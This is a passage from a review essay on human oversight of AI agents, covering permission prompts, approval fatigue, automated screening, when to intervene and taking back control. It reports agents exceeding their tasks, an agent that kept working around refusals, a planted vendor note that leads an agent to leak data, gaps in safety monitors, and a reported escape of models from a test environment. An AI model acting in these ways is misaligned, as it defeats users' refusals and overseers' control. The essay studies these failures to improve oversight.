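| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
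| The same facts as a consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People approved slightly fewer safe requests as the screens showed more information, so part of the improvement could come from a greater reluctance to approve any request. But they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. d′, a measure of that ability, was about 1.26 for the short description and 1.77 for the ledger, calculated from the totals in the table.

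Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reorganising the same facts into a ledger cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and the same number with the log.

Decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description. Suppose one request in 200 is unsafe and the rates in the table hold. Using the ledger for all 200 would take roughly 56 more minutes and lead to about 12 more refusals of safe actions, but it would raise the chance of stopping the unsafe one from 45% to 76%. That could be worthwhile if every request were to send files out of the company, but hardly anyone would accept it for every file an agent opens.

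The rates would probably also be different outside the study. The volunteers were unpaid and had no stake in the outcome. Every other request they saw was unsafe, which would keep most people alert. Hossain and colleagues expect the main danger to be approving requests out of habit when violations are rare.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve one action after another gradually stop looking closely at them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when that article was written, and 97% by the time of the company's August 2026 announcement. Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows they are willing to say no to the agent. But someone may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejections don't show that people check plans for danger.

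For the August announcement, Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

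Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using these results to justify the change. The setting also probably made the testers less careful than they would be in real work. They worked in an environment created for the study, with no projects of their own to lose, so they could reasonably assume that nothing bad would happen. A developer who saw the same command on their own laptop might well stop. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

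The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, the decline fits the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited and what developers report about themselves.

Many users also turn off approval requests for some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

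### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve them by default. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

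About 77% look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but they wouldn't have helped the accountant, who was expecting a request to send a report to the auditor. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to allow read-only access, which stops an agent from damaging files but still lets it leak what it reads. Many people see this risk, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

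People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code later may not reveal what an action did, since a command that exposes a password, for example, may leave no trace in the finished program.

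Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more requests. The survey can't establish whether warnings make people careless, but it suggests that telling people about past incidents won't be enough to make them read requests.

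A diff shows line by line what has changed in a file. Developers who looked at diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without checking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

When a person refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate controls for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. If the accountant refuses to send report.csv, the agent might paste the same rows into the body of an email, so "don't send supplier rows in any form" would be a better refusal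 than "no".

They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A system that learns from 50 hurried approvals may infer that the user no longer wants to be asked, when the user was only trying to meet a deadline.

### Rules that people write for themselves

Users could avoid some of this by deciding in advance, while they have time to think. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, for example buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

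Some participants approved every action individually. Others decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. Only the difference between writing rules and individual approval remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing the rules was included.

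The main reason is that participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

When a request did appear, the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action individually. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because anyone strict enough to choose "never" saw no requests in that category. But the rule-writers stopped fewer actions even counting those that "never" blocked, so this difference can't explain the whole result. They may have felt that writing rules had already protected them. Yan's study can't test that, but participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that stopped the fewest actions.

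Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if it was harmless. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and they might have welcomed that call in real life. The money and the messages were also imaginary. More worryingly, 17 of 23 rule-writers let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people who decided on each action individually. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without blocking anything the tasks required. But participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

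### Fewer requests

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent permission requests or an automated reviewer that users had little control over.

Making mistakes reversible can reduce the number of approval requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it, so the user needs to approve only sensitive access, such as reading files outside the project. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it, and the success rates were almost the same. Codex also needed 0.4, because it runs commands in a restricted area first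 and requests approval when a command has to leave it.

In this test, a program rather than a person approved every request, so the result shows a drop in the number of requests but doesn't show whether people would judge them better. Undoing works only for changes that stay on the computer. The accountant's agent could have written and rewritten files all afternoon without asking, but it would still have had to ask before sending the report. With only one request to review, she might have been less tired of them, but that request would have looked just as harmless.

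### Requests that show consequences

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a way to show approvers what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and records what happens. An approver then sees a short report of the effects, such as which files disappeared, and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

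They tried this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, and on 102 harmless twins with identical commands.

| What the approver saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approver could prevent harm only by being suspicious of everything. The approver was a language model, so these numbers don't measure how well people would do. But a person would face the same difficulty, because the two commands look identical until someone runs them.

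Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried out and then undone. For these, the request has to explain where the contents came from, as the consent ledger does, and the explanation must be correct. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment saw only correct statements, but the program meant to produce them detected 89% of 120 violations when tested. People might trust a confident but incomplete summary more than a plain request, so each statement should link to its evidence and show where evidence is missing.

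### Automated screening

A program that checks every action doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. But in the company's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

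Screening can also fail because information is missing. In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 63% of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm under Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 7% when Caper did the checking. Both the agent and the classifier were models from companies other than Anthropic, so the 63% doesn't measure Anthropic's own product.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may use the two modes for different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

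A check of this kind could help the accountant. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the documents the agent has opened. It could therefore have compared the rule about totals with the step that copied the raw rows, without reading the vendor's note.

Even a perfect check may have to leave doubtful cases to a person. The automated reviewer in Yan's study referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Screening can reduce the number of requests and pick out the important ones, but people will still approve many of these if the request doesn't show them what is wrong.

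## Deciding when to step in

When an agent asks for approval, the accountant knows when she has to decide. If she lets it run and watches it instead, she also has to choose when to step in, and she will rarely be sure that anything is wrong. But she doesn't have to be sure, as long as stepping in is better on average than leaving the agent alone.

### When an intervention pays

Decision theory compares options by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. For an overseer, this leads to a simple rule. Step in if

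p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, r the chance that stepping in puts it right, L the loss this would avoid, and c the cost of interrupting.

Suppose a leak would cost £500, stopping the agent now would prevent it 80% of the time, and the interruption would cost £10 of the accountant's time. If p is the probability that the agent is wrong, stepping in is worthwhile when p × 0.8 × 500 > 10, which means when p is above 10 / 400 = 2.5%. She should stop the agent even if it is 97% likely to be right. For a misfiled receipt that would cost £20, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises to 10 / 16, or about 63%.

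*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a fuller version of the rule. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and decided whether to offer help with scheduling a meeting. Horvitz compared four outcomes, and the same method works when a person decides whether to interrupt an agent.

| | Agent is wrong | Agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| Step in | −£110 | −£10 |
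| Leave it alone | −£500 | £0 |

The £110 is the cost of the interruption plus a 20% chance of losing £500 anyway. When p is 2.5%, both options cost an average of £12.50. In the same table, if stopping a correct agent halfway through an update would do damage and cost £50, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 11%.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to decide whether a person or an automated system should look for failures. The method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs of both mistakes, and how often failures occur. Suppose a miss costs £400 and a false alarm costs £10. An accountant misses 40% of bad files and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, while a scanning program misses 20% and wrongly stops 15%. If 2% of files are bad, the program is cheaper, at £3.07 per file compared with £3.69. If only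 0.5% are bad, the accountant is cheaper, at £1.30 compared with £1.89, because nearly all the program's alarms are now false.

### What waiting gains and loses

The accountant could also wait and see what the agent does next. Waiting gives her more information, but the agent may meanwhile do something she can't undo. Suppose that after one more step she would know for certain whether the agent was wrong, and would step in only if it was. The table shows how much each choice saves on average, compared with never stepping in.

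| | 4% chance that the agent is wrong | 34% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Step in now | £6 | £126 |
| Wait, and the chance of repair stays at 80% | £15.60 | £132.60 |
| Wait, and it falls to 50% | £9.60 | £81.60 |
| Wait, and the email goes out | £0 | £0 |

The only benefit of waiting is that she avoids interrupting an agent that was right. This benefit is large when she has a faint suspicion and shrinks to very little as her suspicion grows. When her suspicion is 4%, waiting is better as long as the chance of repair stays above 32%, but when it is 34%, the chance of repair has to stay above 76%.

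In reality, the overseer won't know how much the next step will reveal. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies when an AI system should step in for a human chess player, and treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The system could pick the move where its help would matter most if it could see the whole game, but during play it has to decide whether to step in without knowing if a better moment is coming.

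An agent's earlier errors can help the overseer decide when to step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of agents' work and found that errors could be predicted better by taking into account earlier errors in the same run. One coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although the step was in a file it had read. In the paper's model, each error raises the risk of another, and the effect gradually fades. The overseer should therefore watch more closely for a while after even a small error. The evidence is exploratory, and one of the two datasets had only 52 errors in the sessions used for testing.

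### Knowledge behind the rule, and trust in its place

Each term in the rule requires different knowledge. To estimate p, the accountant needs to know where the agent tends to fail and what it has just done. To estimate r, she needs to know which controls work and whether the harmful step has already happened. To estimate L, she needs to know the task and its rules, because someone who doesn't know that the auditor is allowed to see only totals can't know that there is anything to lose. To estimate c, she needs to know what would be lost by stopping the agent and how busy she is herself.

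People can misjudge how likely it is that an agent's work is wrong even when they have the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent whose code contained hidden defects, and some didn't correct a defect even after producing evidence that revealed it.

Nobody does these calculations in the seconds before an agent sends an email. Lee and See argue in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is therefore different from reliance, which is a behavior. Someone may trust an agent but not use it because, for example, it takes too much effort to set up.

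Relying on a system too much is called misuse, and rejecting one that would have helped is called disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. With the £500 leak, if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, never stepping in costs the accountant an average of £30 more per file than always stepping in. If it is wrong 1% of the time, always stepping in wastes an average of £6 per file compared with never stepping in.

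Trust leads to good decisions only if it matches what the agent can do, which Lee and See call calibration. It should also have good resolution, so that a large difference in what two agents can do leads to a large difference in how much someone trusts them. Finally, trust should be specific to the task and the situation. The accountant might trust the agent with arithmetic but not with outgoing files, and trust it less just after it has read a document from outside the company.

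People who trust automation can still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Trust is at best a rough estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. It doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be, so the accountant can have good reason to trust the agent and still be right to stop it.

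### What people do on the web

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web agent that they could pause, overrule and restart. Half were standard tasks and half were the participants' own. The paper reports that the resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. But it also reports averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 for the participants' own tasks, which would total only about 500 human steps.

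People stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected mistakes, such as a filter applied too early, or got the agent out of a loop. They also intervened when the agent went against preferences they often hadn't stated. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might not realise the brand mattered until they saw the agent choosing one. And they helped with steps that were difficult for the agent, such as using drop-down menus, or took control in advance because an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

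Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles.

| Style | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent finishes the task |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They tend to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They sometimes hand control back |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently hand control back |

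The researchers set their program to find four groups among 20 people, an average of five per group. The styles are a useful description of these participants, but another sample might divide differently.

People may also respond more to a lack of progress than to a bad action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that the agent's action was about as close to the best available action when people stepped in as when they didn't. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed when they stepped in. This habit works for an agent stuck in a loop, but it could miss one like the accountant's, which made steady progress towards the leak.

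### What people do with coding agents

Programmers mostly wait until the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Waiting makes sense here because developers can usually still undo a change to code after the agent finishes.

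Whether people step in also depends on how easy it is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found that developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, doing so in 13% of those cases. This is probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to remove.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that automatic approval and interruptions both roughly double as Claude Code users gain experience. For the study, Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason.

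| Common reasons for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

Users make most of these interruptions simply to manage the work, and few seem to be attempts to prevent harm. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that users catch more dangerous actions.

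Anthropic attributes both increases to a change of strategy but acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users had less need to interrupt an agent that already stopped regularly. The Decoder emphasized the increase in automatic approval more, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

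Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Without knowing how many errors the agent made, nobody can tell from an intervention rate whether oversight is getting better or worse. The baseline also changed in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans.

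### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested overseers on 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, or "dark pattern", such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

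| Manipulative feature | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Overseers did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 features, equally well on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14, which seems to count the four ties as improvements.

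Much of this success may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 features and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the ones in the table. Overseers avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time on those 11 features and did worst on the five that Operator had asked about. Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the manipulation.

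Overseeing the agent narrowed people's attention to whatever it was doing. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing some actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. The evidence that oversight added mental load comes from interviews, but it fits the experiments in which people had to divide their attention between displays.

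Most participants intervened at the first sign of something unexpected, such as when the agent didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. They probably stopped some harmless runs, but this caution may have been sensible where a mistake would have been serious.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can make its overseer's job easier by asking when it is unsure. She then doesn't have to spot those moments herself, and because the agent waits for her answer, mistakes don't become harder to fix in the meantime. Horvitz treats asking as a third option between acting and doing nothing. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether the accountant wants a file sent. Sending it against her wishes would cost £500, holding it back when she wants it sent would cost £50, and asking would cost £10. The agent should hold the file back if the chance that she wants it sent is below 20%, send it if the chance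 is above 98%, and ask in between.

A question is more disruptive when it comes at a bad time. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email because its users needed more time to read it.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when people would step in, so that an agent could ask them at those moments. Sixteen people rated an agent with this feature 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the agent without it, but only four of the 16 had used both versions. The models learn from when people intervened, which may not be when they should have, so an agent trained on overseers who miss leaks wouldn't learn to ask about leaks.

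Some agents ask far too many questions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports that the models studied asked a question on 82–93% of requests that were already clear. For example, a model told to send "the draft addressed to Sam" would ask which draft the user meant, even though only one fit that description. However, these were small open models choosing between three items in a test environment. The researchers had selected them because they asked unnecessary questions, and one of the five, Phi-4, did so only about 36% of the time. We can therefore infer little about the leading agents from the 82–93% figure.

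Zavattari and colleagues measure the burden on an overseer as

burden = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) / all tasks.

Someone who watches 40 tasks out of 100 and steps in ten times has a burden of 0.6. The measure doesn't count errors in unwatched tasks, so an overseer who ignored the agent completely would have a burden of zero. It is useful only alongside a count of the errors the overseer didn't catch.

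Leading agents seem more likely to ask too little than too much. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents worked for simulated users who sometimes left out requirements, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were about things the task didn't require.

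Telling an agent to ask more or less often doesn't solve this. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found that agents encouraged to ask questions did so on many clear tasks as well as unclear ones, while agents told to ask sparingly often chose an interpretation without mentioning it. Training may work better. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

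But an agent can only ask about doubts it has, and one that follows a planted instruction may have none. The accountant's agent stopped to ask, but only whether it could send the file. The accountant could have prevented the leak if the agent had asked whether to follow the vendor's note and include individual rows.

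## Taking back control

Stopping the agent would have kept the supplier data inside the company, but the auditor would still have been waiting for the totals. The accountant would have had to finish the job herself from where the agent left off. The best measurements of this kind of takeover come from cars that drive themselves for a while and then signal the driver to take the wheel within a few seconds.

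### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has four stages. The driver notices that they need to take over, works out what is happening on the road, makes a first input such as braking or steering, and reaches stable control. The stages often overlap, and many drivers act before they fully understand the situation.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed these steps with 60 people in a simulator. Some drove manually, some watched the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car, travelling at 120 km/h, asked them to take over. The table shows how long it took 90% of the most distracted drivers to complete each step.

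| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many drivers therefore took back control of the car before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. They made these checks up to five seconds later than people who had been driving all along. A driver who hasn't looked in the mirror can't know whether it is safe to change lanes, though looking doesn't prove that the driver understands the traffic.

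The distracted drivers didn't brake later or get closer to the car in front than the manual drivers did, and they drove somewhat more slowly after taking over. Collisions and critical situations were about as common in manual driving. But the simulated car kept driving safely until the person took over, and it had to stop by itself for some drivers who hadn't done so within ten seconds.

### How quickly people respond

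In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

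The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
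| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Age made no clear difference. The effect of available time matters most for interpreting the other results, because it means people often respond slowly by choice. A driver with a minute to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A very short takeover time can signal danger, since people respond fastest when they are about to hit something. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

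Nearly all the studies used simulators, and people who never responded didn't count towards the averages. Accidents also depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. Claims Journal (2017) reported an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who were not in a hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Practice is another reason for caution, because participants often take over several times in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car might do so once in months.

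### Why a fast first action can mislead

In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), 79 people took over driving in situations that weren't critical. Some had been writing an email, reading the news or watching a video, while a control group had no other task. The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group, but those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8–9 cm further from the centre of the lane than the control group did.

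That deviation is small and probably harmless on an empty motorway, but it matters because it did not show in the hand movements. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that people reach for the wheel almost by reflex, but that distraction slows their understanding of the situation, and how well they drive depends on that understanding. The British transport laboratory TRL likewise warns in its review *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021) that drivers may drift across lane markings in the first few seconds. It also found that people tend to use all the time available before taking full control, sometimes to finish what they were doing.

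Drivers can take much longer to steer steadily again than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 drivers in a simulator. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. In both cases, drivers needed about 35–40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. This is more than ten times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, although the two figures come from different experiments and measure different things.

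After the first ten seconds or so, drivers steered more steadily when the automation had switched off on schedule than when it had switched off because they weren't looking at the road. With the schedule, they knew what was coming, but they may also have been less distracted. Choosing when a handoff happens may also help, as it seemed to help Army aviators' comprehension.

People who realise they don't understand a situation tend to act cautiously and look for more information, according to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. But people often don't realise it, so a driver who has just taken the wheel in two seconds may feel in control and see no need to check anything else.

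### How much time to allow

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and recommend planning for more than the first response:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. The buffer is the part of that time left for steadying the car and avoiding the hazard after the driver's first deliberate input. In ten experiments that the review compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) tested different buffers in a simulator and found that about 5–6 seconds worked best for safety and comfort.

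The six-second average is less reliable than it seems. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time the researchers had tested, so they couldn't know whether drivers would have done better with more time.

More time doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve at first as drivers get more time, then slowly get worse, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They describe this pattern only in general terms and want experiments to measure it. In *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, some drivers failed to take over even with ten seconds to do so. Those who succeeded had started within the first few seconds, whatever the time limit.

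### Air France flight 447

According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009, as the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots had several minutes to recover, but they misunderstood what was happening.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | One of the two co-pilots says he has the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
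| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the Atlantic |

In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot kept pulling it up. The sensors began working again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall or in one. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall.

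The stall warning became misleading too. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data the warning relied on. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning sounded again, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. All 228 people on board died.

A pilot had the controls almost at once, so this was an excellent takeover by the usual measure. The crew would probably have survived if he had kept the aircraft level while they worked out what was wrong. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the short notice alone doesn't explain the accident.

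### Taking over from a software agent

No one seems to have made comparable measurements of how people resume an agent's unfinished work. Studies of web and coding agents record when people take over and whether they hand control back, but not how long they need to understand the state of the work when they take over. Applying the four stages to software therefore means extrapolating from driving and aviation.

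People may take far longer to notice a problem with an agent than with a car. The agent vendor TinyFish describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. Security systems picked up signs of it but rated them low and alerted nobody. About 105 hours and 17,600 actions passed before the response team cut off access. One person reading the record at ten seconds per action would need 49 hours.

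The first action is usually easier with software than on a motorway, because the overseer can pause the agent and then work out what is going on. Pausing is still risky if the agent is halfway through updating a database or is serving customers who expect an answer. Clicking "take over" takes only a second and is little evidence that the accountant understands the situation, just as having hands on the wheel is little evidence that a driver does.

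Suppose a person takes over from an agent that has spent an hour on 100 invoices and entered the first 60 in the company's accounts. She may enter those 60 twice if she starts again from the first invoice, but if she starts from number 61, she accepts any mistakes the agent has made so far. She also has to find out what the agent did outside the accounts.

| What the agent leaves behind | Example | Where she can check | Whether she can undo it |
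|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files and records | 60 invoices entered in the accounts | Version history and accounting log | Usually, unless later work depends on them |
| Sent messages | Questions to three suppliers | Sent mail | No, she can only send a correction |
| Open commitments | A promise to pay one supplier by Friday | The text of the messages | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Actions still to come | A payment scheduled for 6 p.m. | The bank's payment list | Yes, until it runs |
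| Misleading input | Hidden instructions in a vendor's note | The documents the agent opened | She can remove the note, but must check the work done after the agent read it |

The open commitments are probably the easiest to miss. Unlike a changed file, which leaves a visible trace, a promise may be a single sentence in an email, and nothing goes wrong until Friday. Pausing the agent may not stop the scheduled payment if the bank's system will carry it out.

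### The handover note

If the accountant were given the whole record, she would have to search for all this herself. TinyFish describes a customer-support agent that hands over to a person when it faces an unfamiliar situation, can't get the data it needs or has little confidence in its answer. The person receives the full conversation, but TinyFish doesn't say whether this includes the agent's actions, its unresolved commitments or the recommended next steps.

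A useful note would start with whatever will happen if nobody does anything. For the accountant, it might read:

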